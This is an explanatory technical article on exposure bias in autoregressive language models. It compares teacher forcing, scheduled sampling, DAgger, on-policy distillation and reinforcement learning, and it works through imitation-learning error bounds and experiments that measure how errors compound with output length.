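# Training sequence models on their own outputs: scheduled sampling, DAgger and on-policy reinforcement learning as remedies for exposure bias

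## Why a model trained on correct text must continue its own

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Large language models work this way, as do most systems for machine translation and summarisation. Developers usually train such a model to predict each token of a correct text from the correct tokens before it. When the model is used, it has to continue from the user's input and its own output so far, including any mistakes.

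Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). The remedies all let the model generate during training and train it on what comes out. Ranzato and colleagues credit this idea to SEARN, a 2009 algorithm for tasks whose output has many interdependent parts. Scheduled sampling mixes some of the model's own tokens into the training text. DAgger, an algorithm from research on imitation in robotics and control, collects an expert's answers in the situations the learner's own actions lead to. Reinforcement learning scores the model's whole outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

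### One sequence as many predictions

Suppose the input is x and the output has three tokens. The model computes the probability of the whole output as a product:

P(y₁ y₂ y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly for any distribution over sequences, so a model loses no generality by working from left to right. The input together with the tokens so far is the prefix, and every factor is a prediction of one token from one prefix. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write for an output of any length:

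log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise this sum over a large collection of texts. The prefix in each term comes from the text itself. If the data contain "I took a long walk", the model learns to predict "long" after "I took a" and "walk" after "I took a long", even if it would have written something else. This method is called teacher forcing, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) credits it to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989). *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) points out that the correct prefixes follow from the chain rule once the objective is to maximise the likelihood of the data.

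Training on correct text is convenient because the whole text is available in advance, so no prediction has to wait for another. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, computes the predictions at every position in one pass, using a mask to hide the later tokens from each position.

This shortcut is not available during generation, because each token must be chosen before the model can predict the next. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks either the most probable token or a random draw. The program appends that token to the prefix and repeats the cycle until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. It never goes back to correct a wrong token.

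### A wrong word and what follows it

Bengio and colleagues warn that one wrong decision can take the model to a region it never encountered in training, where it has not learned how to proceed. The number of such regions is enormous. Ranzato and colleagues consider vocabularies of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, and the 10-word sentences alone allow 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. Training data cover a tiny fraction of these, all from texts in which the writer has not gone wrong.

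In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it is not and then, with that answer in its prefix, justified it by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of such false claims when the researchers presented them in a separate session. In most cases, then, the model could have recognised the second error, which the first had induced.

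This may be only partly exposure bias. Bengio and colleagues argue that errors multiply because the prefix is unfamiliar to the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that errors multiply because language models learn to continue a text consistently. Human writers who begin an answer with "no" normally go on to defend it, and a model that imitates them well will do the same, even when the prefix is familiar.

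Later experiments confirm that the first error helps cause the errors that follow, but they do not decide between the two explanations. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced the first error in three instruction-tuned models' answers about obscure facts, and later errors fell by half whether or not the replacement was true. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's past errors led to new ones in long chains of simple steps, and that trimming the visible history helped. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect of past errors disappeared in those experiments when models reasoned in writing before they answered.

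Snowballing depends partly on training, because training determines how a model continues any given prefix, including a faulty one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) attributes snowballing to decoding rather than training, but Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest fine-tuning on examples in which a wrong answer is followed by an apology and a correction.

Schmidt raises a more basic objection, that a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly under ordinary teacher forcing. Its own prefixes would then follow the same distribution as those in the data, so there would be no mismatch. Schmidt therefore treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise, with better regularisation as the natural remedy. This seems right about the origin of the problem, since a model that made no errors would produce no strange prefixes. But it leaves open how a model should continue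 after an error, and the training data contain few examples of that.

### The same problem in the language of control

Researchers who train machines to steer ran into this problem early. A car that learns from recordings of a careful driver has no examples that begin with the car half off the road. The terms these researchers developed apply to text almost unchanged.

The state is everything the next decision depends on, the action is the decision, and the policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A rollout, or trajectory, is a whole sequence produced by running a policy from start to end, and the horizon T is its number of steps. Arora and colleagues apply these terms to text generation, with the prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and the model as the policy. Appending the token leads to the next state, so generating a text is a rollout.

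When a model works as an agent, its state includes the results of its tool calls as well as its own words, so an early wrong edit to a program changes what the agent reads afterwards. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state this way and treat a whole turn, reasoning and tool call together, as one action.

Behaviour cloning is supervised imitation of an expert, using only states that the expert visited. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with text. To see this, let ℓ(s) measure how far the model's next-token distribution lies from the expert's in state s, so that the expert's own cost is zero. Up to a constant that no parameter can change, teacher forcing minimises

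Σₜ E[ℓ(sₜ)], with each state sₜ drawn from the expert's rollouts,

whereas performance in use depends on

Σₜ E[ℓ(sₜ)], with each state sₜ drawn from the model's rollouts.

The two expressions differ only in where the states come from. If ε is the average cost per step on the expert's states, the total cost over T steps when the model continues its own output is between Tε and T²ε. Arora and colleagues take this bound from the control literature.

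The obvious remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states the model actually reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this online imitation, in which the learner acts and the expert annotates every state it visits. Offline imitation has only a fixed set of recordings of the expert. With text, the expert is whoever wrote the training data, who cannot be asked how to finish a sentence that the model has garbled. Ranzato and colleagues considered the ideal next word after an arbitrary prefix generally intractable to compute. A strong language model can now take the expert's place, which is one reason researchers are using the control literature again.

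Training is on-policy when the current model generates the sequences, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as people, a teacher model or an older version of the same model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares off-policy imitation to watching a chess grandmaster play excellent moves in positions that a novice will rarely reach.

Two measures are often used to compare a model's distribution with that of its source, which is either the data or a teacher. The forward KL divergence is the average, over samples from the source, of the logarithm of the source's probability divided by the model's. The reverse KL divergence inverts this ratio and averages over the model's own samples. Maximum likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, which penalises a model for giving low probability to outputs the source produces. *Trust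 Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the reverse divergence heavily penalises outputs to which the teacher gives low probability, but barely penalises a model for never trying good answers.

For a single next-token prediction, the choice of divergence, such as reverse KL, is separate from the choice of whether the student writes the prefix. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) tested the combinations. Forward KL raised the student's entropy, which is the spread of its next-token probabilities, and reverse KL lowered it, whether or not the student wrote the prefixes. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. If a student becomes less varied after on-policy distillation, the divergence is therefore mostly responsible.

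### Likelihood is not the score

Ranzato and colleagues raised a second problem alongside exposure bias, and later writers often treat the two as one. Training rewards the probability of single tokens, while people judge finished outputs. Translation researchers, for instance, have long used BLEU, a score that counts short runs of words shared with a reference translation. A computer program made almost entirely of probable tokens can still fail every test because of one wrong character. Yang, Visvanathan and colleagues (2024) call this problem "metric mismatch" in *Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles*.

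Bengio and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to an image-captioning model. The likelihood of the correct captions improved, but the captions that the model generated got worse, falling from 28.8 to 28.1 on BLEU-4 and from 89.5 to 87.0 on CIDEr, two measures of overlap with human captions. These results don't show whether the captions got worse because the model had to continue its own prefixes or because the metrics differ from likelihood, since likelihood on correct prefixes accounts for neither. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, is a rescaled form of the same average likelihood, and Arora and colleagues stress that it cannot capture errors that build up during generation.

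Exposure bias and metric mismatch can each persist without the other. If a developer trains a model on its own prefixes but still rewards single tokens of the reference text, metric mismatch remains. If the developer instead scores texts by other writers and gives the better ones more weight in training, the metric influences training, but exposure bias remains because the model didn't write the prefixes. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs changes both the prefixes and the objective, so a gain from it is weak evidence that exposure bias was the cause of the earlier errors. Arora and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier remedies in general. They say the remedies improved results on various tasks, but their inventors gave no evidence that the improvement came from less exposure bias.

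### Three choices

Each method assembles training examples from a prefix s, a target token a and a weight w. Li and colleagues show that, for several of the methods, the update then has a common form. It raises the average of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

where π is the model, sometimes with an added penalty that keeps the model from moving too far. The update treats prefixes, targets and weights as fixed data, even where the model generated them a moment earlier. Methods differ in whose prefixes they train on, who supplies the target, and how they weight each example.

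Li and colleagues tabulate supervised fine-tuning (teacher forcing on chosen example outputs), policy gradients, on-policy distillation and two variants of DAgger in these terms. Their table omits scheduled sampling, so the row for it below follows the procedure Bengio and colleagues describe.

| Method | Whose prefixes | Who supplies the target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | The data's | The data | 1 |
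| Scheduled sampling | The data's, with some tokens swapped for the model's | The data, at the same position | 1 |
| DAgger | A mixture of the expert's and the learner's, usually shifting towards the learner's | The expert, in that state | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The model's | The model: the token it sampled | Teacher's log-probability minus the model's |
| Policy gradients | The model's | The model: the token it sampled | Advantage: how much better the result scored than a baseline expectation |

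An example from Ranzato and colleagues shows how the methods differ. The reference is "I took a long walk", and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". Teacher forcing never uses that prefix. Scheduled sampling may use it, but the target is still the fifth word of the reference, so the model is trained to write "walk" a second time. In DAgger, an expert reads the prefix and supplies a sensible continuation, perhaps a full stop. In on-policy distillation, the model continues the sentence; if it adds another "walk", the teacher will probably assign that word a much lower probability than the model did, and the word receives a negative weight. A policy-gradient method lets the model finish, scores the complete sentence and, in its simplest form, applies that score to every token.

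Exposure bias concerns only the prefix column. The metric can influence training through the weight, as in policy gradients, or through the target. Yang and colleagues take the second approach, building experts for DAgger that search for the next word leading to the best attainable score.

DAgger and on-policy distillation overlap more than the table suggests. Some versions of distillation train the student towards the teacher's whole next-token distribution, so the teacher supplies the target and the method amounts to DAgger with the learner in control throughout. The weights matter in practice because they differ in how much information they carry. Thinking Machines Lab points out that reinforcement learning yields a fixed amount of feedback per rollout, however long the rollout is, whereas a teacher can grade each token. Training with a constant weight of 1 needs a source that can name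 a better token, and for many tasks it is easier to find a person or program that can judge the model's answer.

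## How errors compound with length, and when they do not

A model that makes one error per thousand predictions averages 0.1 errors in a 100-token output if it predicts as well from its own prefixes as from correct ones. If each error makes the next more likely, the average can be many times higher, up to a limit of T²ε = 10, where T is the output length and ε is the error rate per prediction.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear predictor trained on recordings of a person playing a driving game to predict steering angles from screenshots. It failed three or four times a lap on average, and no amount of extra data got it round cleanly. Small steering errors brought the car to the edge of the road, which the recordings hardly covered. A linear predictor was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out images was close to its training error, so neither a weak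 model nor overfitting explains the failures.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Let J be the expected total cost of a rollout in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

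J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof needs only the first mistake. Let εₜ be the probability of a disagreement at step t on the expert's states, so that ε₁ + … + ε_T = Tε. Start the learner and a copy of the expert (deterministic, for simplicity) in the same state and give them the same luck. They stay together until they first disagree, and the probability that this happens at step t is at most εₜ. After that the learner may be in states unlike any in its training, where ε is no guide to its behaviour. So assume the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. The expected extra cost is then at most

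Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

The expression on the left depends on when the errors occur. If they are equally likely at every step, it equals εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. It reaches the full T²ε only if all the errors fall on the first step, where the learner then errs with probability Tε and, if it does, incurs cost on all T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an imitation problem whose cost has exactly this form, (1 − εT) J(expert) + T²ε. Proving a better bound therefore requires some fact beyond ε about the task, the expert or the learner.

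### A sequence in which errors persist

Ross and Bagnell's worst case is artificial, but much milder cases also grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues report an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, about a model that learns to predict the next output from the previous correct one. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

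A string of bits is enough to produce this formula. Suppose that every bit in a correct string equals the one before it, so that some strings are all zeros and others all ones. The model sees only the last bit and copies it correctly with probability 1 − ε. Once a bit is wrong, faithful copying makes the next one wrong too, and only another slip puts the string right. If eₜ is the probability that bit t is wrong, then

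eₜ = (1 − ε) eₜ₋₁ + ε (1 − eₜ₋₁), with e₀ = 0

which works out as eₜ = (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2. Adding up eₜ over T steps gives Kääriäinen's expression. With ε = 0.001, the hundredth bit is wrong about 9% of the time, although the model still miscopies only one bit in a thousand.

| Steps T, with ε = 0.001 | Mistakes if errors did not spread (Tε) | Mistakes in the example | Worst case (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
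| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

When sequence length increases from 10 steps to 100, the number of mistakes rises almost a hundredfold, as expected if mistakes grow with the square of length. In longer sequences the growth slows, because the output approaches a random string, in which half the symbols are correct.

The model in this example never receives an unfamiliar input, since its training data included both zeros and ones and it learned what to output after each. Its errors spread because it continues a wrong prefix as if it were correct. Zhang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did the same when it justified its false answer about 9677. Quadratic error growth therefore doesn't prove that a model is receiving unfamiliar inputs.

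### What one slip costs

On a straight road a driver who drifts a little can steer back within seconds. On a mountain road without a barrier, the same drift may end the journey. Ross and colleagues capture the difference with a number u, the recoverability of the task. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If Q*(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and leaving everything else to the expert, then for every state the learner reaches and every action a,

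Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, expert's action) ≤ u

If the expert can soon return to the kind of state it would have been in without the mistake, u is a small constant regardless of task length, but if even the expert cannot repair the damage, u can be as large as T.

Now let ε′ be the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues show that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′

This follows from comparing rollouts in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Raising t from 0 to T replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. The expected number of disagreements is Tε′, so the total extra cost is at most uTε′.

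A small u is not enough to stop a behaviour-cloned policy's errors from compounding, because the bound depends on ε′ and behaviour cloning controls only ε. In Bagnell's game, the human driver could presumably have steered back from the edge of the road, so u was small, but the learner had seen almost no examples of this and its ε′ was large. Interactive methods such as DAgger try to make ε′ small by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. This would help less on the mountain road, where u is close to T, because the bound there is no better than the quadratic one even when ε′ is small.

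With text, u depends on what the expert is allowed to write next. A misspelt name makes only one word wrong. A wrong sign early in a calculation makes every later line wrong if the expert has to carry on from it, but adds only a sentence or two if the expert can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. In the bit string, if the expert remembers the correct string, a slip makes one bit wrong, so u is 1, but the model disagrees with this expert 4.7 times in 100 steps on average. If the expert copies the last bit instead, the model disagrees with it only once in a thousand steps, but a single slip can make all 100 bits wrong. The model makes the same number of bits wrong in both cases, and the choice of expert determines whether this shows up in ε′ or in u.

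Bagnell recommends treating T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can still have consequences, rather than as the number of decisions. A system that translates a book one sentence at a time, seeing only the current sentence, makes hundreds of thousands of predictions, but an error in one sentence cannot affect the translation of later ones.

### A guarantee without the horizon

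Ross and Bagnell take the per-step error rate as given and work out how much error it can cause over a whole trajectory. Foster and colleagues start instead from the number of demonstrations, n, and ask how close to the expert a cloned policy will get. They find that the error over a whole trajectory need not depend explicitly on T if three conditions hold. Training must minimise logarithmic loss, the negative log-probability of the expert's actions, as teacher forcing does. The expert must be among the policies that the learner can represent, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step.

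The argument is shortest when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic. Let Π be the set of candidates and |Π| their number. A candidate that contradicts any demonstration gives probability zero to an action the expert took, so its logarithmic loss is infinite and training discards it. Now consider a bad candidate, one that would depart from the expert somewhere along the way in more than a fraction q of the expert's runs. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−qn). The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most |Π| e^(−qn). To push this chance down to δ, it is enough that

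q = log(|Π| / δ) / n

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, q is about 0.0018. The surviving policy follows the expert throughout at least 99.8% of runs, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. It may fail completely in the other runs, but if the total reward in a run is at most R, its average loss over all runs is at most Rq.

Language models are probabilistic, so they need a more general argument, which rests on the chain rule for the KL divergence. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. When one divides the expert's product by the learner's, the environment's responses cancel, and the logarithm turns what is left into a sum:

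KL(expert's trajectories ‖ learner's trajectories) = Σₜ E[KL(expert's action in sₜ ‖ learner's action in sₜ)], with each sₜ drawn from the expert's rollouts

The right-hand side is the teacher-forcing objective, up to a constant, while the left-hand side compares whole trajectories, including those in which the learner goes wrong at step three and never recovers. So a model trained only on correct prefixes is still fitting a distribution over complete outputs, and each demonstration is one sample from that distribution, however long it is. Other measures of single-step error, such as the share of wrong actions, do not add up to the likelihood of a sequence in this way.

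*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the resulting guarantee in terms of the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The squared distance between the distributions of the expert's and the learner's trajectories is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n. When the expert is deterministic, the expected loss of reward is at most about R times this quantity, so doubling the data halves the bound. When the expert is random, the bound involves the square root of this quantity, so halving the loss can take four times the data.

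### Why both results are true

Suppose the learner departs from the expert in a fraction q of runs, typically at one step. Its per-step error rate over T steps is then about q/T, so Ross and Bagnell's bound gives T² × q/T = Tq. Foster and colleagues' bound gives Rq, which is the same if the loss at every step can be as high as 1, because R then equals T.

The results seem to conflict because they hold different things fixed as T grows. The quadratic bound holds the per-step error ε fixed, so a longer task means a higher chance of going wrong somewhere. But when the same parameters are used at every step, a demonstration twice as long provides twice as many examples to learn from, so for a fixed number of demonstrations ε tends to fall as T grows, which removes one factor of T. The other factor depends on how the task is rewarded. In a maths problem with one right answer, a model can lose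 at most 1, however many lines of working it writes.

If the learner has separate parameters for each step, the first of these savings disappears. With a million candidates for each of 100 steps, log |Π| is a hundred times larger, and q in the example above rises from 0.0018 to about 0.14. Transformers keep the saving because they share parameters across positions. But a longer task may also be harder and need a larger set of candidates, in which case length affects q again through |Π|.

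The formula is too loose to apply literally to a large network. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has a log |Π| of about 11 billion, so the guarantee would need more than 11 billion demonstrations to be informative. The guarantee also covers only the policy that minimises the loss exactly, which real training may not find. The result is better evidence about how error changes with length than about how large the error will be.

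Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. They trained imitators by behavior cloning, varying the number and length of the expert's runs. For a given number of runs, the imitators did not fall further behind the expert when the runs were longer.

Foster and colleagues also proved that in the worst case an interactive learner needs about as many trajectories as one that only watches an expert. Suppose the only decision that matters comes up at random in one run in a thousand, regardless of earlier actions. A learner will need about a thousand runs to encounter it, whether the learner or the expert is acting. Interaction may still help a great deal on easier tasks, but any claim that it helps in general requires an assumption they did not make.

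### When the learner cannot match the expert

The obvious assumption to drop is that the learner's candidate policies include the expert's. Bagnell considers this far too strict for most learning problems. In the driving game, a linear predictor could drive well enough, but it probably could not reproduce one person's steering in every situation. More recordings did not improve the predictor, as they should have if it could reproduce that steering.

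The elimination argument fails when no candidate matches the expert, because enough demonstrations will contradict every candidate. The learner has to make some mistakes, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that it must then interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious. Suppose one candidate errs at 2% of steps and always recovers, while another errs at 1% of steps and leaves the road each time. The second looks better on the expert's recordings, which don't show what happens after a mistake because the expert made none.

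Robots are often in this position because their bodies and sensors differ from those of the people they imitate. So is a small language model that learns from a much larger one. But on-policy distillation also does better than supervised fine-tuning in cases where the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the student should be able to represent the teacher. Sriraman and colleagues set out to explain those cases.

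### When the expert makes mistakes

Their explanation is noise. They suppose that a clean expert π* exists, but that the learner only has access to a corrupted version,

π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν

At each step this noisy expert follows the clean one with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution ν. It could be a teacher model that usually gets the next step of a proof right but occasionally samples a bad token, or a person who makes typing errors. Sriraman and colleagues compare the learner with the clean expert, which is the crucial difference from the earlier analysis. If the aim were only to reproduce the noisy expert, Foster and colleagues' guarantee would still apply, and behaviour cloning would learn the mistakes too.

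The noise leaves a demonstration of T steps untouched with probability (1 − η)ᵀ. With one bad step in a hundred and a thousand steps, that is about one demonstration in 23,000. In all the others, the noisy expert strays at some point and continues from a state that the clean expert might never have reached. The later part of the correct path hardly ever appears in the data. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed to come within Δ of the clean expert can grow roughly as

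(1 − η)^(−T) × log|Π| / Δ

This is exponential in the horizon, and it holds for any offline method, even one given the exact values of η and ν. The exponential is harmless while η is below about 1/T, because the first factor then stays under about 3. Above that, the factor grows very quickly.

An interactive learner can avoid the problem because it decides where the rollout goes. It takes the action that it currently considers best, asks the noisy expert what to do in the same state, and records the answer without acting on it. A bad answer at one step therefore cannot spoil the states that follow. Over many rollouts the noise averages out, and the number of rounds needed grows at most as

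T² × log|Π| / (Δ² (1 − η)²)

The growth is now polynomial instead of exponential. Sriraman and colleagues also show that some tasks require growth at least proportional to T, so interaction does not always remove the dependence on the horizon. It can if, among the actions the compared policies would take, the noise never makes any action much more likely than those policies do. Their method for that case needs a number of samples proportional to |Π| instead of its logarithm, which makes it unusable for any large model.

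These results assume that the learner knows the noise distribution, which it rarely does in practice. Sriraman and colleagues treat unknown noise only for deterministic experts. If the noise rate is at most α and the noise puts at most a share ρ of its probability on any single action, the right action has a probability of at least 1 − α, and any wrong action at most αρ. The right action is therefore the most likely one as long as α(1 + ρ) < 1. Under this condition an interactive learner can identify it, and the number of rounds no longer depends on T. Typing errors fit the condition well because they are spread over many possibilities, but a misconception that the teacher holds consistently does not, and the learner cannot tell it apart from correct answers however many questions it asks.

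### Two small experiments

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on a task in which small transformers add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate sums. With a nearly perfect expert, behaviour cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' analysis would suggest. They then made the expert noisy, so that it corrupted each token with probability 0.2 until the first error, and every token after that. With this expert, their interactive method reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning learned nothing even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

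Standard on-policy distillation learned nothing either, although it is interactive. Its student samples each next token at random, while the method of Sriraman and colleagues always takes the student's most probable token. This difference matters a great deal here because the expert gives only corrupted answers once the prefix contains an error. A student that samples at random will often make an error, and after that it can learn nothing from the expert. Training on the model's own prefixes is therefore not enough if the expert cannot give useful advice about them.

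For a more realistic test, the researchers used school-level maths problems from the GSM-8K benchmark, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student, both from Google's Gemma 3 family. They made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At the normal temperature, the teacher solved 59.89% of the problems, and all the interactive methods clearly beat behaviour cloning. At the high temperature, the teacher solved none. One version of the researchers' method still learned something from it, while behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation stayed at zero.

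The result at the normal setting has two possible explanations. The student may be unable to represent the teacher because it is much smaller. The teacher also gets four problems in ten wrong, so it is not a clean expert, and its ordinary errors may be the cause. The high setting is more of a stress test than a model of real data, since nobody would choose a teacher that solves no problems. Both experiments are small, and Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not follow their idealised pattern.

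### Which conditions hold for language models

Language models share their parameters across positions, so which of these results applies depends on the other conditions. One is whether the model can represent its expert, which varies with the source of the data. A student can come close to a teacher of its own size and design, but it is less likely to match a teacher a hundred times larger, or the thousands of people who wrote its training text, some of whom knew things that appear nowhere in the prefix.

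The effect of noise in the demonstrations depends on their length and on what the developer wants. An error rate of one per thousand tokens does little harm in 50-token answers, but at that rate a 10,000-token chain of reasoning contains ten errors on average. These errors may not matter if the developer only wants text that resembles the source, but they do if one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A developer with an answer key can discard the demonstrations that fail, but if most fail, the teacher has to generate many for each one kept.

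In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers for a student with 4 billion parameters. They compared the student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's, and the two sets of predictions diverged more as the reasoning grew longer. They take this as a sign that errors accumulate, but it is weak evidence. Two different lines of reasoning lead to different next tokens even if both are correct, and that difference is likely to grow with length.

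The teacher's predictions drifted apart in the same way. Wang and colleagues conclude that the teacher also does poorly when it has to continue the student's flawed reasoning, and that it mostly assigns low probability to the student's tokens without identifying better ones. If they are right, this weakens the case for interaction. Sriraman and colleagues' theory assumes that the expert is equally noisy in every state, and Ross and colleagues' u is small only if the expert can recover from the student's mistakes. A teacher whose guidance gets worse the further the student strays meets neither requirement.

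Recoverability is the condition developers can change most easily, because they can let the model correct itself. A model that has to commit to each answer immediately may carry an early mistake to the end. If it reasons in writing first, it has a chance to notice and repair the mistake. This may be why past errors did no further harm to models that reasoned first in the long chains of simple steps.

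## Measuring exposure bias in trained language models

In theory, a model's total error may grow in proportion to the length of its output or as fast as the square of the length. To see how a trained model behaves, researchers have it continue prefixes from real text and prefixes it wrote itself. If exposure bias does harm, the model should do better after the real prefixes, and the gap should widen as the prefixes get longer.

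### Swapping the prefix

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, ran this test on a 16-layer transformer that they had trained on half of wiki-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model received the first 20 tokens of an article and then a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, either from the article or from the model itself. It then wrote 20 more. The researchers summarised the outcome in two ratios, both of which exceed 1 if the model's own prefixes do harm. One compares the quality of the continuations:

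EB-M = score after real prefixes / score after the model's own prefixes

The score is BLEU or another standard measure of quality or diversity. The other ratio concerns only the next token. If d(s) is the distance between the model's next-token distribution and the true one after prefix s, then

EB-C = average d(s) over the model's own prefixes / average d(s) over real prefixes

The true distribution of Wikipedia text is unknown, so He and colleagues used a 16-layer transformer to generate a training set and trained a 4-layer transformer on it. They could then compute the correct probabilities after any prefix from the larger model.

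| Ratio | 20-token prefix | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M (BLEU), model's own prefixes | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| EB-M (BLEU), real prefixes with words shuffled | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| EB-C, model's own prefixes | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| EB-C, real prefixes with words shuffled | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

Swapping the model's prefixes for real ones changed every quality and diversity score by less than 1%. Only one score, a measure of diversity, rose slightly with length, from 1.002 to 1.008. Shuffling the prefixes lowered BLEU by 6 to 10%, so the test can detect damage. Crowdworkers also saw almost no difference in quality, at most 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated the continuations of real prefixes about 3% more consistent with their context.

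Tianxing He and colleagues also had the model generate some text after a shuffled prefix before they scored its output. The more text it generated first, the less the shuffling harmed the scored output. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it stops errors from accumulating.

The model mainly recovers fluency. In one sample, it continued its own text about Frank Headlam, an air force officer, by describing him as chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and a pilot of Japanese Zero fighters. Text can score well on BLEU by using ordinary word sequences, even if its claims are false. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a model is good. He and colleagues point out that a model that picked each word without looking at the earlier ones would easily get a low ratio. ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, mostly had EB-C ratios below 1 but wrote worse text than a teacher-forced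 model.

The experiments cover one corpus, short continuations and prefixes of up to about 100 tokens. He and colleagues sampled tokens from the model's full distribution or from its 40 most probable tokens, with similar results. They did not try greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable complete output it finds.

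### Adding up the error

Arora and colleagues measured error over much longer outputs. They gave the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, 50-token prompts from the same Wikipedia collection, and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. For an expert they used a copy of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on the collection. At each step they took the KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the expert's. Let R(l) be the sum of these divergences over the first l steps when the model continues its own text, and ε(l) the average per step when it continues real text. Then

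excess error = 100% × (R(l) − l ε(l)) / (l ε(l))

This measure is zero if the model predicts as well from its own prefixes as from real ones. For GPT-2 with plain random sampling, it was 39%. It rose almost linearly with text length, so the error per token kept increasing and the total grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues call the growth near-quadratic, but the total remained far below the quadratic bound. Over several hundred tokens, that bound is several hundred times the error of a model without accumulation, and GPT-2's total was about 1.4 times that error.

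Perplexity does not reflect this growth because, like ε(l), it is averaged over prefixes from real text. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with ε(l), but only 0.40 with R(l)/l, the average error on the model's own text.

EB-C and excess error measure nearly the same thing, yet with random sampling EB-C was 1 to 3% and excess error was 39%. Length is an obvious difference, and the choice of distance may also matter. He and colleagues used distances with an upper limit, whereas the KL divergence has none, so a few prefixes after which GPT-2 gives almost no probability to the expert's preferred token can dominate the average. The 4-layer transformer was also trained on text written by its expert, while GPT-2's expert was trained specifically on Wikipedia and GPT-2 was not, so some of the 39% may reflect a difference in style. The expert's predictions are also less reliable after GPT-2's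 stranger prefixes.

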